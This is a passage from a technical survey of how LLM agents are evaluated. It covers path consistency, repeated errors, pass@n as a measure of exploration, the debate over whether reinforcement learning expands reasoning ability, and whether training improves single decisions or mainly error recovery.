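| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 |

All four models were less accurate on questions where their paths varied more. But a hard question could cause both the variation and the errors, even if the variation itself does no harm. A hard question may take more searches, and each extra step gives two runs another chance to differ. If two runs agree at each step with probability 0.9, they are identical 73% of the time over three steps but 43% over eight. In Mehta's data, questions with longer runs had more distinct sequences.

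The last column shows the link after adjusting for difficulty, which Mehta measures by how often all four models answer the question correctly. The link is still strong for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude was both consistent and correct on most questions. The adjustment may also remove too much of the link, since each model's own answers count towards the difficulty of the question.

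Difficulty does not always increase variation. On the 36 hardest questions, there were 61 cases in which a model used at most two sequences, and in 52 of them its most common answer was marked wrong. About 30% of those answers were correct but in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a scientific simulator, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.1's results varied most on simulator outputs of medium length, where the agent had to decide which parts to read. It always got many of the questions with the longest outputs wrong. Variation can therefore be greatest on tasks of medium difficulty, with repeated successes on easy tasks and repeated failures on the hardest. A correction that assumes a linear relationship between difficulty and variation will miss this.

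Yagubyan's results have the same weakness. The comparison of 90.2% with 61.2% mixes easy and hard tasks, so difficulty may explain some of the apparent benefit of a stable tool order. The mix could also hide harm from varying arguments, because arguments varied most on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", where the scoring accepted almost any approach that checked the calendar.

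The divergence at step 2 in Mehta's summary is mostly a result about Llama, whose runs had split by then on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. In a closer comparison on 100 questions, two Llama runs took the same first action only 38% of the time. Because all ten runs start from the same prompt, this low rate directly measures how unstable Llama's first decision is.

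Llama's accuracy was 71.7% on questions where its runs split early and 85.8% where they split later. Difficulty may explain some of this gap too. But agreement at step 2 was a poor guide to which questions a model got wrong. On the smaller set of 100 questions, Mehta tested how well this agreement separated the questions a model answered correctly from those it didn't, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.49 for Llama and 0.60 for Claude, which was the highest. Agreement among the ten final answers was a better guide, with scores between 0.62 and 0.71 for the three models where Mehta found it the best predictor. Some of the different first searches presumably led to the same facts, and the agent may have recovered from some of the poor ones.

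### Errors that repeat

In Mehta's search study, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, although voting would remove many errors if they were independent between runs. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the four models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions and got 87% to 88% of those right. This rule still lets through wrong answers that an agent repeats in every run.

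*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), a later study of coding agents, looked for such cases in 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task for each model. GPT-5 submitted a change to the code in every run, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five changes failed the tests. Monitoring only whether GPT-5 finished its work would have missed these failures. All five changes also failed on 33 tasks for Llama 4, seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

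Mehta argues that the agent misreads the bug in the same way each time, citing the resemblance between the five failed changes. On a scale where identical texts score 1, GPT-5's failed changes for the same task had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.53 for changes for different tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two attempts at the same bug will usually touch the same files and use the same names, whether they are right or wrong. Comparing the failed changes with successful ones for the same task would be more informative.

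In the study, a model could also take a consistent number of steps and still submit very different changes. Claude's number of steps varied least between runs, but its submitted changes were the least similar of the four models', with a textual similarity of 0.13. Gemini's were the most similar, at 0.42. Claude also solved the most tasks, 65% compared with Gemini's 50%, but four models are too few to establish a trend between varied solutions and success.

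### Different paths that are equally good

One objection to all the path measures is that two different paths may be equally good, and Claude's varied solutions support it. Rabanser and colleagues themselves note that varied paths can help an agent get around unexpected obstacles, and they let users leave the path measures out of the overall score. In a simple example from Bank-World, the agent owes a customer $204 and can validly post either one credit for the full amount or two credits of $121 and $83.

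In the refund example, a harmless choice can lower an agent's order score. If the agent always succeeds, but opens the order first in half of its runs and looks up the prices first in the other half, its outcome consistency is 1. Its order score averages only 0.75, because half of all pairs of runs differ. Rabanser and colleagues still point out practical reasons to prefer a fixed path. Varied sequences are harder to audit and undo, and they make the cost of a run harder to predict.

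The objection is strongest for actions that change nothing, such as doing lookups in a different order, wording a search differently but finding the same record, or phrasing a thought or closing message differently. None of these studies gives good evidence that such variation causes failure. Variation seems much more likely to do harm when some runs skip a required tool, or when runs differ in the amount, item or recipient in a call that changes a record.

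The order of actions can matter too. In the truck sale, two attempts by Grok both correctly calculated that $10,105.91 was left over. The customer wanted to keep some of it for payroll but hadn't named an amount. One attempt asked the manager and waited for the answer, then put $6,000 into the customer's operating account and used the rest to repay a credit line. The other put the whole sum into the operating account and offered to change it later. Rupawalla's grading requires the customer's instruction before the payment, and fails even an agent that guesses $6,000 correctly. (τ-bench's check of the final database would not catch such a guess.)

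A measure of step order gives the same penalty when an agent pays before asking as when it swaps two lookups in a run of the same length. To distinguish these cases, someone who knows the task has to specify which actions can be swapped and which must come first.

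## Search agents and the reading of pass@n as exploration

An agent that takes a different path in each run has more chances to find one that works. Many researchers therefore read pass@n as a measure of exploration. If pass@n keeps rising as n grows, they say the model is exploring and holds solutions it seldom produces. They take the value at large n as the limit of what the model can do. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a training method, describes pass@k at large k as "the model's exploration boundary". *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts the problems that a model fails in all of k attempts, and treats a model with fewer such problems as having a higher limit.

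This is test-time exploration, which means sampling a model repeatedly without training it in between. Exploring usually also means trying different things, and pass@n doesn't measure whether the agent did that.

### What makes the curve rise

For a single task where each run succeeds with probability p, pass@n is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so p determines the whole curve. A second run raises pass@n by p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. An agent that improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 gains 9 percentage points from a second run instead of 25, even if it tries as many approaches as before.

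Suppose two search agents have to find out when a film's director was born, and both succeed half the time. The first always sends the same two queries and finds the right page, but misreads the date in half of its runs. The second words its queries differently each time and finds the right page in half of its runs. Both have a pass@5 of 97%. Pass@n stays at 100% for an agent that reaches the answer by a new route in every run, and at zero for one that tries a different wrong route in each of 64 runs. A rising pass@n curve therefore shows that some runs succeed and others fail, but not at which step they diverged or how many approaches the agent tried.

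On a benchmark, the curve also depends on how p is spread over the tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with p = 0.5 on every problem to one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a success rate of 50%. With five attempts the first reaches 97%, while the second stays at 50% for any number of attempts.

They also derive exactly what the benchmark curve measures. Let G(τ) be the share of tasks with p of at least τ. Then

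pass@n = ∫₀¹ n(1 − τ)^(n−1) G(τ) dτ,

which is a weighted average of G. The average τ under these weights is 1/(n + 1), or 50% for n = 1 and about 1.5% for n = 64. Pass@64 thus depends mostly on how many tasks the model solves at least once or twice in a hundred runs. If we knew pass@n for every n, we could work out the complete spread of p over tasks, but nothing about the steps inside the runs.

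### The dispute over reinforcement learning in mathematics

The reading of pass@n as a limit became important in an argument about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the right ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to solve new problems this way by comparing trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that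 training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a more recent example with Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The second row is the average of three training runs.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
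| After reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |

The final difference of 0.8 points is about one standard deviation between training runs, so here the curves meet and may not really cross.

Two problems are enough to make the pass@n curves of a base model and its trained version cross. If the base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.03, its success rate is 16.5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first probability to 0.8 and lowers the second to zero, the success rate rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

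Zhou found losses of this kind. On problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts, but still had a fair chance of solving within 256 attempts, training lowered pass@256 by 39 points. Zhou attributes this to the training method learning from groups of eight attempts. At p = 0.01, a group contains no correct attempt 92% of the time and so gives the method nothing to reinforce, while updates from other problems keep changing the same model. Zhou avoided the loss in this setting by keeping the model close to the base model on problems where eight base attempts had all failed. Pass@256 was then 73.0%, above the base model, and the success rate also improved, to 29.0%.

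Deng and colleagues gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. In every pair of models, each solved at least one problem that the other never solved. Training had made some problems solvable and others unsolvable, at least within 640 attempts.

### Lucky answers and multiplied steps

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. Dragoi and colleagues point to probability problems whose test set has only 30 different answers. Picking one of these at random is right 3.3% of the time, but gives a pass@64 of 89%. The base model reached 100% on these problems with 8,192 attempts. On problems that differed from the training data, the base model solved 14.9% of them in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After reinforcement learning with the same group-based method that Zhou used, these figures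 rose to 22.7% and 12.0%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the written reasoning and the answer were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. With this stricter criterion, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts on two years of the American mathematics competition AIME. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts, and absent on a benchmark with many physics problems.

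But guessing cannot explain everything. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the unit tests. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' result, because a base model may eventually produce a valid solution, even if that takes many more attempts than producing a correct answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 problems that a small model failed at temperature 0 before training and solved afterwards. With ordinary sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

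Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training can produce new abilities by making individual steps more reliable. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 gives 16.8%. They trained models only on single operations in artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% with the trained models.

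Wang, Li and colleagues call this a new capability, but in their example the model became more reliable at five steps it could already do. A model with a success rate of 0.24% per attempt has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. The same problem is therefore likely to fall outside the model's limit in an experiment with 128 attempts and inside it in one with 1,000. Pass@128 can thus make an improvement in reliability look like a new ability.

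### Adding the interaction budget

A model can solve a mathematics problem in one piece of text, whereas a search agent's answer depends on what it finds along the way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed pass@(k, T), the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run has an interaction budget of at most T rounds. They record a separate set of runs for each value of T and apply the usual pass@n estimator. At T = 0, the agent must answer without searching.

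They used 100 mathematics problems without tools and 200 questions from HotpotQA, the dataset in Mehta's search study. Half of the questions compare two things, such as two people's ages, so the agent can look up each one separately. The other half have two stages. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first has to find out who the director is. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The search tool always returned the same paragraph for the same query, so the environment did not add variation of its own, unlike in τ-bench.

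The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 other HotpotQA questions, rewarding only a correct final answer. They trained a second copy to imitate expert runs on the same questions. They built these runs from the dataset's notes on where the evidence is. Each model then attempted every question 64 times for each value of T, at temperature 0.7. The table gives the results on the two-stage questions with T = 5.

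| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |
| Imitation | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning scores slightly below the base model at the smallest n and 4 points above it at the largest, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. It solved five questions that the base model never solved, and failed one that the base model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do on tasks that require one search to build on another. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents were ahead of their base models as the number of runs grew, on tasks that included a grid game and multi-turn programming.

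The interaction budget mattered less than the design of the questions suggests. With a single search, the base model solved 67 of the 100 two-stage questions at least once, although Zhai and colleagues argue that no amount of resampling can make up for the missing second search. Allowing a second search raised this to 76, and allowing five rounds raised it to 77. One search may have been enough when, for instance, the model already knew the director's name and could search for that person directly.

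More rounds could even lower the success rate. On the comparison questions, the base model's rate fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k, T) cannot fall as T grows, but their proof assumes that an agent leaves the extra rounds unused. The base model evidently behaved differently with more rounds, perhaps by continuing to search when it should have answered. After reinforcement learning, the agent's success rate fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%, so part of the advantage of training on these questions came from avoiding most of that decline.

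Setting T to zero also shows how much the agent can score without searching. Under this setting, the imitation agent solved 67 of the comparison questions at least once in 64 runs, compared with 6 for the base model. The expert examples it was trained on always ended in an answer, so it had probably learned to commit to one. When a question asks which of two people is older, a guess is right half the time. With searches allowed, the imitation agent's pass@64 was 85%, but that figure doesn't show how many answers were guesses.

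### How firm the boundary is

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of tasks it would solve at least once if it had unlimited runs. They counted the tasks it solved at least once in 64 runs. These two sets can differ considerably, because an agent with a 1% chance of solving a task on each run fails all 64 runs 53% of the time (0.99^64). At the usual 95% confidence level, 64 failures in a row are compatible with any success rate up to about 4.6%.

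If two identical agents both have p = 0.01 on a task, exactly one of them will succeed at least once in half of all such experiments. Across twelve tasks like this, the sets of tasks they solve would differ by six tasks on average, although the agents have the same abilities. If each of six differences is equally likely to favor either agent, a split of 5 to 1 or 6 to 0 in either direction occurs 22% of the time. The 5 questions gained and 1 lost are therefore weak evidence of an expansion.

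The mathematics problems, which Zhai and colleagues included as a control, support the same conclusion. The imitation agent solved five problems that the base model never solved and lost none, although its training contained no mathematics. That difference is as large as the one behind the main claim. The comparison between the two trained agents is more convincing, because the reinforcement-learning agent solved nine two-stage questions that the imitation agent did not, and missed only one that the imitation agent solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. However, there was only one complete training run of each kind, and the reinforcement-learning agent's pass@64 was 78%, just one point above the base model's, when Zhai and colleagues tested it 150 training steps before the end.

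They tried to measure the uncertainty by simulating new sets of 64 runs, using each question's observed success rate as its true p. A question with no observed success has p = 0, so it never counts as solvable in any simulation. A question with one success in 64 drops out of the solvable set 36% of the time. As a result, the simulated solvable sets averaged 77 questions, compared with 81 in the real one. The procedure leaves out the most important uncertainty, which is whether the base model would have solved the five extra questions with more runs.

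The curves also had not reached a plateau. With three rounds of interaction, going from 32 runs to 64 raised the base model's score by 5.0 points and the trained agent's by 4.2. Each gain is about as large as the gap between the two at T = 5. Running the base model a few thousand more times on the five questions would be a much better test.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation also fits poorly with the idea that training created a new capability. They conclude that reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies the base model already had. If so, the base model probably has a small chance of solving the five questions, and training made those successes more frequent. They support this explanation by measuring how improbable the trained agent's text is under the base model. The reasoning was more improbable than the search queries, which they take to mean that training mainly changed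 how the agent uses what it finds. But the ratio between the two is almost the same for the imitation agent's text, so queries may just be easier to predict. Their reading of the five questions is more informative because it locates the failures at a particular step, which no value of k or T could do. The base model usually found the first relevant paragraph, then repeated the original question, made the next query too specific or picked out the wrong name.

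Zhai and colleagues also measured exploration directly, by counting how many different sequences of search queries an agent used in 64 runs of each two-stage question. The averages were 40.1 for the base model, 45.5 after reinforcement learning and 14.7 after imitation. The imitation agent tried about a third as many sequences as the base model, but its pass@64 was only 4 points lower. Using pass@64 to compare how much these agents explore would therefore miss most of the difference. One weakness of the count is that two wordings that return the same paragraph count as different searches.

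### When to report pass@n

Benchmark designers disagree about whether to publish pass@n. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with eight runs per task. It ranks agents by success rate and adds pass@8 as an "indicative ceiling" on what they can do. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a success rate of 18.4%, but Gemini solved more tasks at least once (pass@8 of 37.3% against 34.0%) and fewer tasks in all eight runs (pass^8 of 6.5% against 8.8%).

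Calling pass@8 a ceiling goes too far. Vidgen and colleagues note that the eighth run added at most one point to any agent's score, but a score that barely changes at eight runs can still rise substantially with more runs. If an agent's probability of success per run is p = 0.01 on a fifth of the tasks, those tasks add only 0.2 points to its score between the seventh and eighth runs, but another 17 points between the eighth and the 256th.

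Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, a benchmark of structural-engineering work, ran each scenario three times and decided against reporting pass@3. Their reason is that it "would reward retrying", whereas they want to know how an agent performs when it gets one attempt. They sort the scenarios into those that succeeded in all three trials, in one or two, and in none. Across nine models, 82.9% of single trials on the standard tasks succeeded, but only 67.3% of the combinations of model and scenario succeeded all three times. (The share with no success is 1 minus pass@3, so a reader who wants the figure can still work it out from the three groups.)

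Pass@n is the appropriate measure when a checker can pick out the good run and the failed runs do little harm, as when unit tests check the programs Codex writes. Reinforcement learning also meets these conditions, because the answers are known and a failed attempt uses only computing time. If attempts are made in groups of eight, pass@8 is the chance that a group contains at least one correct example for the training to reinforce.

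The checker has to be very strict when successes are rare. If p is 0.01 and the checker also accepts 1% of the failed runs, about half the runs it accepts are failures. The number of runs matters too, since an agent with p = 0.01 needs a hundred on average to succeed once.

Most people who use a search agent have no such checker, because they ask questions they don't know the answer to. Zhai and colleagues could pick out the successful runs only because HotpotQA supplies the answers. For someone who runs Zhai and colleagues' trained agent once on a two-stage question, the relevant figure is 33.5%. To reach 81%, someone would have to recognize the right answer among 64, and voting doesn't solve this if the right answer is rare. An engineer who receives three structural designs and can't tell which is sound has a similar problem. In these cases the success rate and pass^n are the figures to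 report.

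## Agents whose success rises in training while their single decisions do not improve

Reinforcement learning usually raises an agent's success rate, whether or not it lets the agent solve new tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the study that found trained agents ahead of their base models as the number of runs grew, also tested whether training improves individual decisions. It compared the next actions of a trained and an untrained model placed at the same points in a task. At more than half of these points, the trained model's actions were no better, and its advantage appeared after something had gone wrong.

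### How a final reward reaches single steps

Their main training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The method then calculates

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If Aᵢ is positive, training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, and if it is negative, training lowers it. When 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets the same number, whatever it contributed. As *TRIAGE* (2026) points out, this punishes useful exploration in failed attempts and reinforces redundant or harmful actions in successful ones.

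Much of this evens out over many attempts, because an action that ruins runs turns up more often among the failures. But the method is slow to remove mistakes that the agent can repair. A formula from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, shows why. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s, q(s, a) the probability that it then succeeds, and h(s) its overall probability of success from s. Among the successful runs that pass through s, the share that took action a is

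π(a|s) · q(s, a) / h(s).

Suppose an agent takes a wrong turn 30% of the time, and succeeds 80% of the time after the right turn. If the wrong turn always leads to failure, it appears in none of the successes and 68% of the failures. If the agent instead recovers from the wrong turn 72% of the time, the wrong turn appears in 28% of the successes and 38% of the failures. Training still discourages the wrong turn, but much more weakly, and this effect shrinks further as the agent gets better at recovering.

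### Two models at the same point

Zhu and colleagues used two tasks in which a program can score each step. In FrozenLake, the agent has up to 70 moves to cross a grid and reach a goal without falling into a hole. The map is known and the result of every move is predictable, so a program can calculate exactly how good each move is, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the unit test results and revises it, with up to ten submissions. Each step's score is the share of tests the submitted program passes.

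Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after training. They collected states from the middle of runs, half from the base model and half from the trained one. Each model then chose its next action 16 times from every state, and they compared the average scores. Each state included the history, so both models chose with the same history, whereas two whole runs of a coding agent soon have different ones.

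The trained model had the higher average in 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states. Its average score over all states was, if anything, slightly lower.

The same thing happened gradually during training on DeepCoder-MT, where the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.331 while the average score of a step fell by 0.097. The step scores came from a fixed set of 512 states from the base model's runs. As training changes the model, those histories look less like its own, which may account for some of the decline. The comparison of the two finished models is fairer because half of its states came from the trained model.

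Part of the FrozenLake result may come from the scoring, which lowers the score by 5% for every extra move needed to reach the goal. A move in the wrong direction adds two moves, one out and one back, so it scores about 10% less than the best move (1 − 0.95²). The training reward has no such penalty: reaching the goal in 60 moves gets the same reward as reaching it in 10. Training could therefore produce an agent that wanders more without succeeding less often.

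Falling into a hole, by contrast, scores zero. An agent that avoids one fall but makes ten detours has about the same average score as before, but does worse in ten states and better in only one. The share of states won is therefore a poor measure of how much the decisions improved. The average score is more informative because it accounts for the size of each mistake, but it didn't rise either.

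A different weakness of the unit-test score is that a submission can pass fewer tests and still be useful. An agent that suspects its whole approach is wrong may start again with a program that does worse at first, or submit a version to find out which inputs cause failures. Both choices lower the step score but may raise the chance of solving the problem, so some of the trained model's "worse" steps on DeepCoder-MT could be good ones.

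Averaging 16 actions also measures the quality of decisions but not their stability. A model that chooses a perfect action half the time and a worthless one otherwise gets the same average as a model that always chooses a mediocre one. FrozenLake has only four possible moves, so the same samples could be used to measure stability by counting how often each model's most common move came up among the 16. Without that count, we can't tell whether training made the model's choices more predictable.

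### What changes after a mistake

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the comparison after inserting an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had an even smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. They also let both models continue from these states to the end of the task.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
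| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an error where the trained model chose better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success of the base model after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success of the trained model after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

A smaller test on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, gave a similar result. Given 191 histories containing a faulty tool call, the trained model corrected the error with its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. The trained model also tended to make worse choices than the base model early in a run and better ones later. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training mainly strengthens error recovery and the ability to keep going through a long task.

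The higher success rates after an error are not enough to support this, because the trained model also succeeds more often from the start. The reversal in the step scores is better evidence, but it is a little puzzling in FrozenLake. An agent that has moved the wrong way there is on another square of the same map, and agents reach such squares in ordinary runs too. Only the history differs, because it now includes a move the agent didn't choose. The trained model may just handle an odd history better, which is not quite the same as noticing a mistake and repairing it. A good control would give both models the same square with a history that leads there sensibly. Zhu and colleagues call their inserted errors proxies.

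An agent's own mistakes may also be harder to repair than inserted ones, since an agent that has misread a task once will probably misread it again. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) studied runs of Qwen3-8B on tool-calling and customer-service tasks, with no errors inserted. They had another language model mark every clear error and judge whether the agent later corrected it. Before training, the agent corrected only 18.7% of its errors. Ordinary training on final reward reduced the number of errors but left the share corrected largely unchanged.

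This result is nearly the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. The two studies differ in tasks, training methods and what they count as an error, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Li and Cai also compared each model on its own runs, where a trained agent can make fewer errors by avoiding difficult situations, even if it chooses no better once in them. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt that gains from reinforcement learning always come from recovery.

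### Taking away the spare moves

Recovery uses steps, so if the gains come from recovery, they should shrink when steps are scarce. Zhu and colleagues tested this by measuring pass@8 under different interaction budgets, using Zhai and colleagues' two-way measure. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. BudgetMix is a training method they propose as a remedy.

| Task | Model | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | 100% |
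|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Base | 30.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| FrozenLake | Ordinary GRPO | 28.7% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 72.4% |
| FrozenLake | GRPO with BudgetMix | 37.6% | 61.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | Base | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT | Ordinary GRPO | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | GRPO with BudgetMix | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |

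After ordinary training, the FrozenLake agent is almost 11 points ahead of the base model when it has all 70 moves, but 1.6 points behind when it has a quarter of them. This small deficit could easily be noise, but the deficits in programming are larger, at 4.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 11.3 points for Qwen3-8B, which fell from 42.8% to 31.5%.

A short budget makes some FrozenLake maps impossible because even the shortest path is too long. Zhu and colleagues calculated how many maps remained solvable, and both models solved far fewer. The short budget made no programming task impossible, since a perfect first submission would always have been enough.

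There are two other possible reasons for the lost lead, besides a reliance on recovery.

The first is the use of pass@8. As in mathematics, the trained model could fall behind over several attempts even if its single runs had improved. The success rate at each budget would show whether this happened.

The second is that the agent had practiced only with the full budget. In *ASTER* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues trained two copies of a model to solve mathematics problems with a programming tool. One copy could make up to 10 tool calls per problem during training and the other up to 50. With only 2 calls allowed in the test, the first copy solved 51.5% of the problems and the second 32.3%. With 256 calls, the first solved 77.7% and the second 83.0%. The copies had the same starting point and the same kind of reward, so the difference comes from the training budget.

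An agent trained with 50 calls per task may use the first few to explore the problem, which makes sense only if enough calls remain to use what it learns. Whether a decision is good therefore depends on how many steps are left. If an agent loses its lead when it is given fewer calls, that doesn't prove its steps were poor for the number of calls it trained with.

### Plausible steps in improbable runs

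If single steps are no better, it is not obvious how the trained model can solve tasks that its base model fails in every attempt. To look for an explanation, Zhu and colleagues examined the probabilities that the two models give to each other's text in runs on Terminal-Bench. They first measured each action's negative log-likelihood under the base model (higher means less probable). It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so most of the trained model's actions are ones the base model might also have taken.

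Small differences multiply over a long run, however. If the base model is half as likely as the trained one to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times less likely to produce the whole sequence. For complete runs, Zhu and colleagues added up

log π_trained(response) − log π_base(response)

over all the turns, where a response includes the model's reasoning as well as its action. The total reached about 228 for the trained model's successful runs and 26 for the base model's. A large gap remained when they compared runs of similar length. They suggest that training makes the model more reliable at putting plausible actions together into a long run.

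This may be right, but the totals are weak evidence for it. A model's own text is always more probable, on average, under that model than under a different one, so the total for the trained model's runs would tend to grow with length even if training had changed only the model's wording. The total also measures the probability of one exact text, while the base model could solve the same task with other words or actions.

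### Training with a different budget each time

BudgetMix changes training only by giving each task a random step budget, chosen from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of steps. All 16 attempts in a group get the same budget, and the prompt tells the model how many steps it has in total and how many are left. An attempt that runs out of steps before succeeding gets no reward.

A tighter move limit makes the final reward depend more on single moves. With a limit of 70 moves, a detour in FrozenLake usually doesn't change the reward, but with a limit of 14 it can turn a success into a failure. Attempts with detours then fail more often, so training discourages detours.

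Across four tasks, two model sizes and three training methods, BudgetMix raised pass@8 over ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and about one at the full budget. Scores for single steps stayed level or rose slightly during training, instead of falling. In FrozenLake, they ended about 0.1 higher than with ordinary training. Because the same scores improve when the training changes, it is harder to blame the earlier decline on flaws in the scoring alone.

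Giving each step its own credit can also improve single decisions. GiGPO, another of the three methods, compares the outcomes of attempts that passed through the same state. According to *My FAULT* (2026), it penalizes a failed attempt at the states that a successful attempt also reached. In FrozenLake, where attempts often cross the same squares, GiGPO improved single decisions, and its pass@8 at a quarter of the budget was 38.4%, well above the base model's. In DeepCoder-MT, where two attempts rarely arrive at the same program, it did no better than GRPO. The finding that single decisions don't improve therefore applies to training that doesn't distinguish between steps, not to reinforcement learning in general.

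Zhu and colleagues compared BudgetMix only with training on the full budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested ten methods of rewarding agents that train with varying budgets. One resembles BudgetMix and stops each attempt when its budget runs out. Over eight experiments, its success rate within the budget was on average 7.6 points below that of the best method for each budget. Another method, which lets the attempt continue past the budget but gives it no reward, was only 3.3 points below. Lamb and colleagues think the model learns from the steps it takes after going over budget, which the first method throws away, though stopping early saves computing time. Varying the budget in training looks like a good idea, but BudgetMix is probably not the best way to do it.

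All of these experiments used small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The main comparison of single steps used one 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, the puzzle FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT, which gives the agent exact feedback after every step. A larger model doing office work might improve quite differently, but this is hard to check because most tasks have no program that can score a single step.

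### Where recovery helps and where it cannot

Recovering from errors is a legitimate way to succeed. Tools fail and web pages change, so even an agent that always chooses well needs to notice problems and work around them. Larger models do this often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and went back to the airline's site, a detour that hardly matters to someone who only wants to see the flights.

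A mistaken step matters a great deal if it can't be undone. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Retrying, a natural way to recover from a failed call, then charges the customer twice.

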